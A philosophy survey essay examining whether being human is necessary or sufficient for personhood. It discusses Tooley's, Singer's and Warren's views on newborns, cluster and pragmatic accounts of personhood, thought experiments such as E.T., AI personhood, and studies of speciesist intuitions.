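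Neither answer is easy to defend. Christian Research Institute's *Attainment of Sentience* quotes the critic Ray, who compares two comatose patients with the same prospects, one of whom has rarely or never been sentient. Ray thinks nobody would treat that patient worse, because "potential counts for everything" in such cases. The other answer requires a theory of what makes someone the same subject over time. Tooley might say that no memories or intentions connect a newborn with the child it becomes, but then he would have to explain why the newborn's injuries are that child's misfortune.

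### Newborns

The capacity view's treatment of newborn babies has turned more people against it than anything else. Tooley openly accepts infanticide and proposes permitting it for some fixed period after birth, such as a week, until psychologists find out when babies acquire a concept of themselves. He argues that finding the exact point is not urgent, because the reasons that make infanticide desirable are usually apparent soon after birth.

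Later in *Practical Ethics*, Singer argues that none of the reasons against killing a person applies to a newborn. A newborn can't want to go on living, so killing it thwarts no such preference. If a right to life requires the ability to want continued life, or to see oneself as a continuing subject, the baby has no such right. It isn't autonomous, so killing it doesn't disregard its choices. Nor would killing newborns make other people fear for their own lives, since anyone old enough to understand a policy of infanticide is too old to be in danger from it. In answers to common questions that Progress Pond reposted, Singer stands by his statement that killing a severely disabled infant is not morally equivalent to killing a person, but says the statement can mislead people who don't know that by "person" he means a being that can anticipate the future.

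Warren was more uneasy. In a postscript dated February 1982, she agreed that her argument implies killing a newborn is not murder, but said that in her own society it is virtually never justified. She argued that newborns are so close to being persons that killing one, like killing a dolphin or chimpanzee, requires a very strong justification. She added that it would deprive people who want to adopt of great pleasure, and that most people value infants' lives and would rather pay taxes for orphanages than let unwanted infants die.

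She then has to explain why the same reasons don't rule out late abortion. She answers that a fetus can threaten a woman's life or health and a baby can't, since the mother can give it up. Birth ends the mother's right to decide the baby's fate, although its own claim to life hardly changes. If doctors could safely end a late pregnancy without killing the fetus, the woman would have no absolute right to insist on its death.

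Most of these reasons depend on the wishes of adults and no longer apply if those wishes change. Warren accepts this. She says that killing an infant is not necessarily wrong in a society too poor to care for it without endangering people who already exist, provided that no other society can help. She also thinks that doctors may let a newborn die if its life would be very short or miserable and its parents don't want to prolong it. Many opponents of infanticide would agree about withholding treatment in some of those cases, but they deny that a healthy baby's protection should depend on whether anyone wants to adopt it.

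Only the claim that newborns are close to being persons is about the baby itself, and it is hard to reconcile with the original paper. In 1973 Warren ranked a fully developed fetus as less like a person than the average fish, and in the postscript she says a newborn is not much more like a person than a nine-month fetus. Yet she now compares newborns with chimpanzees and describes third-trimester fetuses as "highly personlike". If she means that a newborn will soon be a person, she is giving its potential more weight than she did before. If she means that its mind already resembles a person's, she should withdraw the comparison with fish.

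### Which intuitions to trust

Chappell charges that philosophers build these criteria from some of our intuitions and then use them to overrule others, and that charge is most serious here. In *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, Ruth Macklin makes the related accusation that where writers draw the line around persons depends mainly on their underlying values. Her examples include Warren, whom she accuses of a feminist bias, and religious writers whose standard even a zygote can meet.

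An author's motives don't show that a criterion is wrong, and the capacity view led its defenders to some conclusions that few of them can have wanted, such as Tooley's suspicion that we are murdering animals. It is also legitimate to use one moral judgement to correct another. Opponents of slavery did this when they appealed to principles that slaveholders already accepted.

Tooley distrusts the judgement about babies because he thinks people react to infanticide as earlier generations reacted to masturbation, instinctively and without a principle, and so are probably obeying a taboo. But his own argument depends on the judgement that killing a newborn kitten isn't seriously wrong, and he offers a principle for that only after drawing his conclusion from it. If our protectiveness towards babies makes our judgement about them unreliable, our indifference to kittens could also distort how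 we judge killing them. Singer has particular reason to worry about this, since he thinks people habitually undervalue animals.

The judgement that E.T. would be a person is easier to trust, because we have no obvious prejudice in favour of aliens. It is evidence that being human is not necessary for being a person. The case against sufficiency rests on less secure judgements, except perhaps the judgement that patients whose upper brains have died are no longer persons.

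### Warren's later list

By 1997 Warren had revised her list to six items, which Chappell quotes: sentience, emotionality, reason, the capacity to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency. She had dropped self-motivated activity and added emotionality and moral agency. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, none of the six is logically necessary, and our confidence that a being is a person should grow with the number it satisfies. So Chappell's counterexample to requiring emotion, the articulate but emotionless Mr Spock, does not refute Warren's view.

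More importantly, Warren changed her view of the link between persons and rights. In 1973 she held that all and only people have full moral rights. Later, according to Ethics of Global Responsibility's *Moral Agency and Autonomy*, she strongly doubted that moral agency was necessary for full moral status. This fits the two-tiered view that Cushing attributes to her, in which some beings that can feel have a person's rights without being agents.

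On that view, a baby can have full rights before it has most of the traits on her list. It is then a person in the moral sense, so it is no longer an example of a human being who isn't a person, though an embryo that can't feel still is. This answers the infanticide objection better than the postscript did, because a baby with full rights is protected even if nobody wants to adopt it. But it also gives up the 1973 argument's assumption that a being must have a person's mental traits to have a person's rights.

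## Doubts that personhood has conditions

No trait on Warren's later list is necessary for being a person. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone could state necessary and sufficient conditions for personhood, or that stating them would tell us how to treat anyone.

### A cluster of features

Jane English, in *Abortion and The Concept Of A Person* (1975), cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no definition captures the concept of a game. Chess has a winner, but a child bouncing a ball off a wall is also playing a game, and patience needs only one player. Games resemble one another in overlapping ways, and people learn the word from examples.

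English thinks "person" works similarly. Peped's *2.2 Woman’s Rights* (2012), a set of study notes on her paper, quotes her description of a person as "a cluster of features". These include rationality, a concept of oneself and human parents, as well as social and legal features. A typical adult has nearly all of them and a stone has none, so both are easy to classify. A being with only some of the features may have no correct classification, because our use of the word doesn't determine which features outweigh others.

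A cluster concept has no complete list of features, no fixed weights and no cut-off, so it is not a points system. If any three features out of five made a being a person, having at least three would be a necessary and sufficient condition, and we could settle hard cases by counting. With a cluster concept, two people could know every fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it is a person, without either misusing the word. *English on abortion*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario, places the fetus in a "penumbral region" where strict conditions stop being useful.

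To settle the abortion debate by defining "person", opponents of abortion need a sufficient condition that fetuses meet, and defenders need a necessary condition that fetuses don't meet. According to Peped, English grants that everyone can agree on some conditions, such as that being a US senator is sufficient for being a person and being alive is necessary. But a fetus is alive and is not a senator, so neither condition settles the debate.

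English thinks we can often decide what to do without settling whether a fetus is a person. She first supposes that it is, and imagines a mad scientist who hypnotises innocent people into attacking passers-by with knives. A passer-by may kill an attacker in self-defence if the threat is serious enough and running away wouldn't work. If some abortions are like this, they are permissible even if the fetus is an innocent person. If a fetus is not a person, abortion may still be wrong, just as it is wrong to torture animals, which aren't persons either. English argues that human psychology requires morality to protect nonpersons who are very like persons. She concludes that, either way, abortion is justifiable early in pregnancy to avoid modest harms but seldom justifiable late, except to avoid significant injury or death.

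The argument about resemblance is the weaker of the two. It gives the most consideration to animals that look and behave like people, but an intelligent octopus, which looks nothing like a person, might deserve more than the argument gives it. English admits in a note that one of her points here "all depends on the facts of psychology".

A later essay, *A Moral Vindication of Roe v. Wade*, uses the idea of a penumbra to suggest that a fetus acquires greater moral status as it develops. But a borderline case is not a halfway case. If a club admitted only bald men, a man with thinning hair might be a borderline case, but he would not be entitled to half a membership. English avoids this mistake by saying that a fetus has moral claims because it is like a person, not because it is partly one.

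The necessity and sufficiency claims can still be tested on her account. "Bald" also lacks a strict definition, but one man with a full head of hair refutes the claim that all men are bald. Warren likewise asked only for a "rough and approximate list" of criteria, because she thought clear cases were enough for her argument.

The claim that being human is necessary for being a person looks vulnerable, because a Martian who reasons, jokes and keeps promises lacks little in the cluster of features typical of persons apart from human biology. The claim that being human is sufficient is harder to refute, because clear counterexamples are harder to find. A permanently unconscious patient has none of the traits on Warren's 1973 list, but still has human parents, a human body, a name, legal rights and a place in a family. If those features also belong to the cluster, the patient may be a borderline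 case rather than a clear example of a human who isn't a person. Warren then can't easily use the patient as a counterexample, though this doesn't show that being human is sufficient, since human parentage is only one feature among many.

### Moral standing without personhood

Beauchamp also thinks the concept of a person is vague, but his main objection would apply even if the concept were precise. He argues that we cannot infer how to treat a being from any list of mental capacities unless we add a moral principle, such as respect for persons, and that this principle needs its own defence. Tooley could agree, since he gives an argument linking rights to desires. The objection is more damaging to writers who define "person" by mental capacities and then assume that persons have a right to life.

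Beauchamp also doubts that any list of conditions would pick out just the beings people want to count as persons. He considers the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons have desires about their own desires. For example, a long-distance runner might want to run for several hours a day and also have a higher-order desire to cut down. But people seldom reflect like this, so a test requiring it could exclude many human beings we regard as persons. A less demanding test would include some nonhuman animals. And if personhood comes in degrees, an ape in a language laboratory might have more of it than a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease.

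He thinks moral standing has other sources. A being that can suffer, or be deprived emotionally, has some standing even if it has no cognitive or moral capacities, because harm is bad in itself, whatever type of individual suffers it. He also argues that if researchers have an obligation to feed their laboratory animals, the animals have a right to food. Carl Cohen, a defender of animal research, had replied that only beings who can make moral claims have rights. But small children can't claim their rights either, and other people do it for them.

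Beauchamp therefore proposes to "erase" the word "person" from moral argument, while letting metaphysicians keep theorising about persons. We would ask whether anyone may use an infant with anencephaly in an experiment, and on what grounds, instead of asking whether the infant is a person.

Cushing replies to this sort of proposal that a substitute term would revive the dispute, and Beauchamp's own paper supports this. Beauchamp says that moral agents have full moral standing, and that animals and human beings who aren't agents have a different set of rights. We can then ask whether every human being has full moral standing and whether only human beings do, which restates the original two claims without the word "person". His principle about suffering doesn't answer these questions, because killing can be painless and his argument leaves out animals' interest in staying alive. He ends with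 the problem that troubled Steinbock: unless we find some other justification, we should either stop using animals as we do or start using some human beings in the same way.

Dropping the word "person" still has one advantage, which is that nobody could infer "this being has a right to life" from "this being is self-conscious" merely by using that word for both.

### Sapontzis against the moral concept

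Sapontzis (1981), in *A Critique of Personhood*, thinks that the moral concept of a person is both confused and harmful. This concept applies to beings with rights to life, dignity and a fulfilling life. He argues that people confuse it with the descriptive concept, which in everyday use applies to all and only human beings and depends as much on having a human body as on behaviour. We call a newborn baby a person but not a dog, for example, even though the dog may behave more intelligently.

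Like Cushing, Sapontzis asks why the two concepts should apply to exactly the same beings, and he rejects three kinds of answer.

- A rule of language might connect them. In that case "S is a human being" would logically imply "we must respect S's life", and he denies that a fact can imply a value in this way.
- Human nature might lead us to respect all and only human beings. But slave owners knew that their slaves were human and did not treat them as persons, while Hindus and other vegetarian traditions have treated some animals as persons.
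- Morality might be impossible without rationality, so that rational beings deserve respect. But infants aren't rational, and he thinks animals show courage, devotion and other virtues without human intelligence.

The second point shows that respect for all human beings isn't a universal instinct, but not that the societies without such respect were right or had no reason to adopt it.

Sapontzis then raises two moral objections. First, he thinks respect should depend on virtue. He calls it prejudice that someone who robs a blind man has rights because he is human, while a guide dog has none because it is a dog. But this confuses respect for someone's character with respect for their rights. The thief deserves contempt for his character, but it doesn't follow that he has lost his right to life or to medical care. Virtue is also a dangerous basis for rights. Sapontzis extends rights to infants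 because they will develop a moral character, which leaves out a child who never will, though the principle he is attacking protects that child.

His second objection is better. The concept of a person protects those it covers, but it also permits people to treat everything else as they please. When he was writing, people recognised an obligation to fund costly programmes to help a few hundred thousand displaced Vietnamese, yet they killed millions of unwanted dogs and cats every year to avoid the expense and bother of looking after them. This objection concerns how people treat clear cases of nonpersons, so pointing to clear cases of persons does not answer it.

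A defender of the concept can say that "persons have a right to life" doesn't imply that nonpersons have no claims, and both English and Beauchamp grant them some. Sapontzis thinks the contrast with property and nature is part of the word's moral meaning, so extending respect to all creatures would mean giving up the concept, at least in part. Even then, people would need some ranking of lives to decide whether they may kill rats that spread disease. Sapontzis accepts the rule that all and only human beings have rights as a stopgap "if we can do no better", and hopes it is a stage like adolescence.

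### Should bioethics give up the word?

In *The End of Personhood*, Blumenthal-Barby (2023) urges bioethicists to stop using the concept. She would have them ask directly how we ought to treat a being and why, with the help of other concepts such as interests, sentience and respect. Kramer, in *Prospects for Engineering Personhood*, identifies three complaints in her paper:

1. Tying moral status to personhood begs the question.
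2. People have used the concept to deny moral status to beings who had it, and may still be doing so.
3. The concept fits new cases badly. Her examples include human-brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and animals with some human cells.

The first complaint is that theorists assume that human persons matter, look for the features that make them matter, and then judge everyone else by those features. This isn't always circular, because a theory has to start somewhere, and the judgement that ordinary adults matter is as safe a starting point as any. Theorists go wrong when they assume that a being unlike those adults couldn't matter as much.

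Some evidence from hospitals supports her second complaint. In *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, Matthews (2024) reports helping to run a study involving patients with disorders of consciousness, their families and clinicians, in which questions about personhood came across as "puzzling and offensive". Matthews also quotes the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, whose sister Carla died at eighteen months. If anyone had asked whether Carla was a person, Lindemann says, the family would have pitied them for being a philosopher and said "Of course". Vilius Dranseika, Ivars Neiders and Brian Earp respond to this kind of gap between ordinary and technical usage. According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, the title of their reply calls for an end to talk of personhood "only in the philosophers' sense".

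Karola Kreitmair, whose reply Matthews endorses, distinguishes the words to use with a family from the concepts to use in a theory. Families' offence is a reason for tact, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Matthews adds that courts and doctors need to assess people's capacities when they decide who can manage money or consent to treatment.

Matthews also argues that abandoning the concept would leave a common mistake uncorrected. Many people believe that someone diagnosed with dementia has already ceased to be a person, or soon will. The decline usually takes eight to ten years, and most people with Alzheimer's disease keep many of the relevant capacities, some of them even into the middle stages. He thinks philosophers should say so. But Blumenthal-Barby could correct the same mistake by describing what these patients can still do and feel, without using the word "person".

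Kramer would repair the concept instead, and suggests, as a first attempt, that a person is a sentient being whose interests command respect. Busy medical staff could then ask one question rather than several. Kramer says that the definition would include patients in a vegetative state, but a patient who has permanently lost all consciousness isn't sentient. And before we could say whether a mouse is a person, we would have to decide whether its interests command the right sort of respect, so the definition saves time only once someone has answered that difficult question.

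Kramer worries that if bioethicists replaced personhood with concepts such as sentience and interests, they might model those on healthy adults too, and so keep the same bias. In *Personhood and the Public's Definitions of a Human*, Evans (2024) gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a long description of the view that having certain capacities is what makes someone human in the morally important sense. Only 12 per cent agreed and another 3 per cent strongly agreed. The most popular definition was a religious one based on the image of God and the soul, followed by a biological one based on DNA.

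Evans expects the public to dislike one of Blumenthal-Barby's substitutes, "welfare subjectivity", for the same reasons. It seems to come in degrees, and a human being could lose it. He thinks "respect" would be acceptable because it doesn't depend on anyone's capacities.

The survey supports Cushing's prediction, though it can't show that the capacity view is false. "Respect" appeals to people who already believe that every human being has equal value throughout life. Tooley would ask why a permanently unconscious patient is owed the same respect as anyone else, and the argument about sufficiency would begin again. Blumenthal-Barby might welcome that argument, since she wants people to give their reasons openly. Her third complaint is also compatible with clear cases, because a concept that can't classify a brain organoid can still classify an ordinary adult.

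### Is personhood something we decide?

In *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, Macklin argues that every proposed definition of "person" prescribes how to use the word rather than describing how people use it. She infers this from the widespread and persistent disagreement about what the word means, and concludes that we choose a definition rather than discover one. The disagreement doesn't prove this, because people can disagree for a long time about a question that has a correct answer, particularly when they care about the consequences.

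Farah and Heberlein (2007), in *Personhood and Neuroscience*, also deny that there is anything to discover, but for a different reason. They review attempts to define personhood in psychological and neurological terms, and find none that is both specific and non-arbitrary. They conclude that the concept doesn't correspond to any real category, and that an innate, evolved brain system leads us to see persons in the world. If they are right, our confidence about clear cases may reflect only how that system works. But English would also expect strict definitions to fail, and games exist even though nobody can define them. An evolved tendency to see something also doesn't show that it isn't there, since we probably evolved to notice faces, which are real.

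In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) base a theory on the decision itself. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their practical concern is how to treat AI systems that act on their own. They describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, owed both by and to the person, that a community confers on something it can identify and address. They borrow the idea of a bundle from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can separate the rights of ownership, so that someone may use land but not sell it.

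Two of their examples show how different the bundles can be. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have duties to care for it. Neither depended on anyone believing that the ship or the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court might similarly hold an AI program responsible if the program earned enough to pay its running costs and outlived its owner. They would ask which obligations are useful to assign, without first asking whether the program is really a person.

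On the view that personhood is a status communities confer, being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person, because communities have granted that status to rivers and denied it to slaves. This is a convincing account of legal personhood, but Leibo and colleagues also apply it to moral personhood and treat the distinction between natural and legal persons as largely a relic. They therefore face Laitinen's objection that, on such a view, a society of consistent racists would wrong nobody.

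Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer. They say that calling something a person makes an emphatic political claim about which obligations ought to come first, so an abolitionist can call a slave a person before the slave is legally a person. But they judge such claims by their usefulness, and slavery was useful to slave owners. They therefore need to say whose purposes count, which is close to asking who has moral standing.

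Considering the rights and duties in the bundle separately doesn't avoid this question either. A community might sensibly give a newborn a right to life but no duties. But Noonan and Lee disagree with Tooley about whether it ought to give the newborn that right.

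## What imagined beings can prove

Philosophers often test claims about persons on beings who don't exist. They keep the meanings of "human" and "person" fixed, change the facts, and ask whether the claim still holds. Write Hx for "x is a human being" and Px for "x is a person". Let □ mean "in every possible case" and ◇ "in at least one possible case", with ∀x for "for every x" and ∃x for "there is an x". The strict forms of the two claims, and what would refute them, are then:

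| | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessity** | □∀x(Px → Hx) | ◇∃x(Px ∧ ¬Hx): a possible person who is not human |
| **Sufficiency** | □∀x(Hx → Px) | ◇∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Px): a possible human being who is not a person |

A person who is not human would refute the claim that being human is necessary for being a person, and a human who is not a person would refute the claim that it is sufficient. No single being can refute both, since it would have to be both human and not human. Logic can't settle whether an imagined being is a person. Somebody has to judge that, and in the moral sense of "person" it is a moral judgement, however detailed the story.

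### E.T.

Cushing uses the film alien E.T., who is rational, sentient and highly intelligent but not human, against the strict necessity claim. His premise is that killing E.T. would be murder, as wrong as killing a normal, innocent adult human being. Saying only that it would be wrong to kill E.T. would prove little, because most people also think it wrong to kill a rare plant or a neighbour's dog. Cushing says that the overwhelming majority of the students he has asked agree with his premise, and that many people who share this judgement eat meat. The risk that E.T. was carrying an interplanetary disease might be a good reason to kill him, but the same reason would apply to a human carrier.

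Anyone who accepts that a nonhuman person is possible has to give up the claim that being human is strictly necessary for being a person, because that claim rules out even one possible exception. They can still hold the more modest claim that every person we know of is human.

One can reject the premise without contradicting oneself. But then one has to explain why killing E.T. is less serious than killing a human, and we would not accept "he isn't one of us" as a reason from E.T.'s people if they started killing human beings.

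Cushing also concludes that species can't settle anyone's status as a person. He argues that E.T. equals or surpasses us in everything else that might matter, so comparing E.T. with us isolates species as a factor. But the comparison covers only beings who have the relevant capacities. It can show that they don't need to be human to be persons, but it leaves open whether being human is enough to make someone without those capacities a person.

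So the E.T. case is not evidence against the claim that being human is sufficient for being a person. To conclude from it that a human embryo isn't a person, one must also assume that only capacities like E.T.'s can make anyone a person, and people who agree about E.T. disagree about that. A fair test of sufficiency would compare two beings who both lack those capacities and differ only in species. In such cases, by Cushing's own account, most people think that a baby or a severely disabled human being has a person's basic rights.

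### The space traveller

Cushing tells his readers what E.T. is like, but Warren's space traveller has to find out for himself whether the inhabitants of an unknown planet are people or a source of food. Warren suggests that he might first look for religion, art, tools or shelters, which would be good evidence that the inhabitants are people. The absence of these things would be much weaker evidence that they are not, because people might have outgrown them or never developed them. She therefore relies on the five mental traits on her list rather than on culture.

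If the inhabitants turned out to be people, they would be counterexamples to the strict necessity claim, like E.T. The moral premise that beings with enough of the traits have full moral rights, whatever their biology, is as plausible here as it was for E.T.

But Warren then applies the list to human fetuses, and Chappell objects to this second use. Chappell accepts that an exceptional parrot or chimpanzee might turn out to be a person, and so might a possessed fridge or a whole species, either newly discovered or already known but changed. We might need something like Warren's list to judge such beings, because we couldn't go by their species. Chappell says that, because "we have met humans before," nothing follows from this about how to judge human beings.

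Chappell compares the mistake to one about knowledge. A philosopher who imagines that an evil demon is deceiving him may have to justify his belief in a table from scratch, but people don't ordinarily know that a table is there by doing this. Chappell also doubts that a real traveller would use a checklist to decide whether the inhabitants were persons. The answer might not be a simple "yes" or "no", and the traveller's judgement would depend on the inhabitants' whole way of life, including much that he couldn't put into words.

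Warren could reply that how we recognise persons is separate from what makes them persons. A jeweller may recognise gold by its colour, but its atomic number makes it gold. If certain traits make aliens persons, it would be odd if something quite different made us persons. Chappell can avoid most of this oddity by saying that humans and aliens both belong to kinds whose members typically reason, but this doesn't explain the parrot or the fridge.

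The story doesn't settle which of these answers is right, because Warren never says that the traveller meets any children. Suppose he lands beside a nursery. The infants can feel pain but can't yet reason or communicate on many topics, so the list gives him little reason to spare them. Then their parents arrive and start talking to him. Most people would now think it terrible to eat the infants, although he has learned nothing new about what they can do. Chappell would say that he has learned what kind of creature they are. Warren might say that he has learned how much the parents would suffer, or that the infants will soon be people. This is the same dispute as the one about human newborns, and it is no easier to resolve when the infants are imaginary aliens.

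### Two human species

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Chappell quotes, gives a counterexample about human beings. Suppose we discovered that we are really two species, which are almost indistinguishable but can't interbreed. Carruthers thinks it would plainly be objectionable for the majority to withhold moral rights from the minority merely for being a different species.

That moral premise is about as safe as any in this debate. The minority would be our neighbours and colleagues, and we never based their rights on whether the two groups could have children together. If *Homo sapiens* names the majority species, the minority are persons who don't belong to it, and the necessity claim is false in its biological sense. The case is also more threatening than E.T.'s in one respect, because if scientists actually discovered this, it would refute even the modest claim that every person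 we know of belongs to *Homo sapiens*.

Yet Carruthers calls both groups "human beings", as most of us would, and in that everyday sense the case isn't a counterexample. Someone who says that only human beings are persons can reasonably reply that she wasn't defining "human" by who can breed with whom. She then has to say what she does mean by it, and if she means "having a mind like ours", E.T. may count as human.

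Carruthers treats withholding rights in this case as obvious speciesism. Chappell agrees that the discovery would change nothing morally, and mentions *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals as a possible real example, apart from the detail about interbreeding. But Chappell concludes only that there can be more than one species whose members are persons because they belong to it. The case gives no reason to prefer Carruthers's conclusion. We would presumably treat the minority's babies, like its adults, as we treat the majority's, so we can't tell from the case whether they owe their standing to their capacities or to their species.

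### Upper brain death and reprogramming

In *Personhood*, Tooley discusses upper brain death, brain transplants and what he calls the reprogramming argument. These cases concern human beings who may not be persons, so they bear on whether being human is sufficient for being a person.

In some real patients, the upper brain has died but the body still breathes. If such a patient is a living human being but not a person, then even the weakest form of the sufficiency claim, that every actual human being is a person, is false.

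The argument depends on an easily missed moral premise, that what remains of such a patient has no right to life. Relatives who say "She's gone" are claiming that a particular individual no longer exists. They could believe this and still refuse to let anyone test drugs on the body. Tooley might answer that they are showing respect for who she was, as people do with a corpse. A defender of the kind view would say that she is still there, terribly injured.

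Brain transplants make it easier to accept that the person and the organism have separated. Imagine that surgeons move a woman's upper brain into another skull and that the patient who wakes up remembers her life. Many people would say that she has moved. If her old body goes on breathing, it looks like a living human organism that is no longer her. This time nobody can argue that she has nowhere else to be and so must still be in it. But the case is no longer a real one, so it bears only on the strict claim. It also doesn't settle whether the old body is now nobody or a different, severely disabled human being.

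Tooley also distinguishes damage that cannot currently be repaired from damage that makes resuscitation impossible. This distinction matters for Lee's suggestion that surgeons may one day repair a brain that never developed properly. If surgeons regrew an adult's upper brain with none of its old contents, it would be unclear whether they had brought the patient back or produced someone new.

Reprogramming raises the same doubt without any injury. Even if Tooley is right that replacing all of an adult's memories, beliefs and personality traits destroys an individual, the human being is a person both before and after the procedure, so this isn't a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. The case instead challenges the idea that a person simply *is* a human organism, which Pruss relied on when he argued that he was once a fetus.

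A counterexample would need a gap. Suppose the technician wipes the brain at noon and installs the new memories and personality at one o'clock. On Tooley's principles, there seems to be a living human being at half past twelve but no person. But the patient at that point is very like the one in Lee's imagined coma, whom Lee thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill. The two philosophers draw opposite conclusions about nearly the same brain, which suggests that their theories shape their judgements of the case at least as much as the reverse. By contrast, people with very different theories recognise E.T. as a person.

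### Decisions and discoveries

Sapontzis calls counterexamples from science fiction "insignificant". He first argues that the convincing ones aren't really nonhuman. He says Mr Spock and the other Vulcans of *Star Trek* differ so little from earthlings that they are human beings "even if not exactly *Homo sapiens*". Nobody investigates someone's biology before deciding how to treat them.

But this concedes the point. If Spock is a person and doesn't belong to *Homo sapiens*, then belonging to *Homo sapiens* isn't necessary for being a person. Sapontzis can still say that every person is human in a looser sense, which for him depends partly on having a human body. If "human" is loosened further to mean just "person", then E.T. is human too, as Cushing observes in a note, and the claim that being human is necessary for being a person becomes trivially true.

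Sapontzis's second reply is more interesting. He argues that invented creatures can't reveal what our concepts are, because those concepts developed for ordinary experience. In support, he quotes the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote in a 1964 paper on robots that extraordinary cases "call for decisions and not for discoveries". Sapontzis says the same about the three persons of the Trinity, and adds that much religious language is metaphorical.

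This warning is reasonable, since past usage may not determine whether a talking spider counts as a "person". If it doesn't, a philosopher who announces the answer is recommending a use of the word. But usage is broader than Sapontzis suggests. Tooley's *Personhood* appeals to the "common sense generality" of the concept, and mentions deities, angels and disembodied souls alongside extraterrestrials. People talked about some of these long before science fiction, and a believer who says that God listens and forgives usually means it literally.

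The warning has less force against a moral judgement. Warren's traveller does face a decision, but he can decide badly. If he eats inhabitants who were pleading with him, he can't defend himself by saying that English had no settled word for them. Sapontzis has little basis for disagreeing, because his remarks about science fiction concern only the descriptive concept of a person, and he too wants people to respect many beings who aren't human.

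Putnam's remark does give us a reason to be careful about which imagined beings we trust ourselves to judge. E.T.'s audience has had a whole film to grow fond of him. Fewer of Cushing's students might say that a spider with exactly the same mind is a person. If so, something besides the capacities Cushing lists is affecting their answers.

### Artificial persons

Warren thought self-aware robots would also be persons if anyone built them. Consciousness comes first on her list of traits, but philosophers now disagree about whether an artificial person would need it.

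In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system with no experience of any kind could in principle be a person. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that persons have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have both powers without experience. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens with very different philosophies could share, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think adding a requirement of sentience would be a mistake. They don't believe that current AI systems have the two powers, or that future ones will develop them spontaneously. If someone did design a system that had them, they would count it as a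 person, but they wouldn't simply give it the same rights as a human being, because its identity and the conditions of its survival would be so different.

Rawls's conception concerns membership of a political society, which isn't obviously the same as having a right to life. He says the two powers are necessary for that membership. If so, human beings who will never have them are not members, and Rawls faces the same problem over sufficiency as Warren.

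Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, take the opposite view of consciousness, arguing that a being deserves the kind of personhood humans have only if it has a unified conscious life that lasts over time and includes strongly positive and negative experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one wouldn't have this kind of consciousness. But they don't rule out artificial consciousness. Hoel's post introducing the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), calls it "inappropriate" to deny personhood to AI merely because it runs on silicon.

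Neither pair of writers thinks that being human is necessary for being a person. E.T. can't settle their disagreement, because Cushing made him both rational and sentient. One would have to imagine an E.T. who argues about justice and makes plans for his life, but feels and experiences nothing. It is much harder to be confident that destroying him would be murder.

Cushing can also stipulate that E.T. is sentient, but nobody can do that for a real machine. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, thinks we may build systems without knowing whether they are persons or fall far short of personhood. A thought experiment might show that such a system would be a person if it were conscious, but we still wouldn't know whether it was conscious or how to treat it.

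### What people say when someone asks them

Cushing's evidence about E.T. is what his students told him. Psychologists have studied related judgements more systematically. In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2020), participants imagined two sinking boats and chose which to save, or said they couldn't decide. One boat carried people and the other dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. The main study included 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults.

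With one human in one boat and one dog in the other, 85 per cent of adults saved the human and 8 per cent saved the dog. Among children, 35 per cent saved the human, 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the other boat held a hundred dogs, 61 per cent of adults still saved the human, while 71 per cent of children saved the dogs. (According to the abstract, "almost all" adults chose the human over a hundred dogs, which is hard to reconcile with 61 per cent.) Wilks and colleagues then asked another 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The pattern was similar, so the children weren't merely reporting which animals they liked.

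Children's ratings of the intelligence and sentience of humans, dogs and pigs were similar to adults', so something else must explain the difference between the age groups. But dogs and pigs differ from us in both species and mental capacity, so the study can't show how much each matters to people.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated the two with a story about magical snow. Long ago, the snow made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, and their descendants inherited the change. Only the clever ones of either species could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future, but all could feel pain and emotion equally. The participants were 64 adults and 58 children in the United States and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were aged six to ten. Participants again chose between boats. In the averages below, −1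 means everyone saved the person and +1 means everyone saved the monkey.

| Choice | US adults | Spanish adults | US children | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally limited monkey | −0.58 | −0.56 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any person | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

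When the two minds are equal, adults clearly favour the person, so species matters to them in itself. But when only the monkey can talk and plan, their averages are close to the midpoint. Together, these results fit neither a pure capacity view nor the idea that people always put human beings first. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes a more one-sided pattern in earlier studies, in which people give humans greater protection even when the animals have higher cognitive capacities, and even when the humans can't suffer and arguably have no interests left.

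These results don't contradict Cushing, because someone can choose to rescue one being before another and still believe that both have a right to life. A father who saves his own daughter before a stranger's still thinks the stranger's daughter is a person. Likewise, an adult who saves the human before the talking monkey might think that both are persons but that we owe more to our own kind. To test Cushing's premise, researchers would have to ask people whether killing the talking monkey would be murder.

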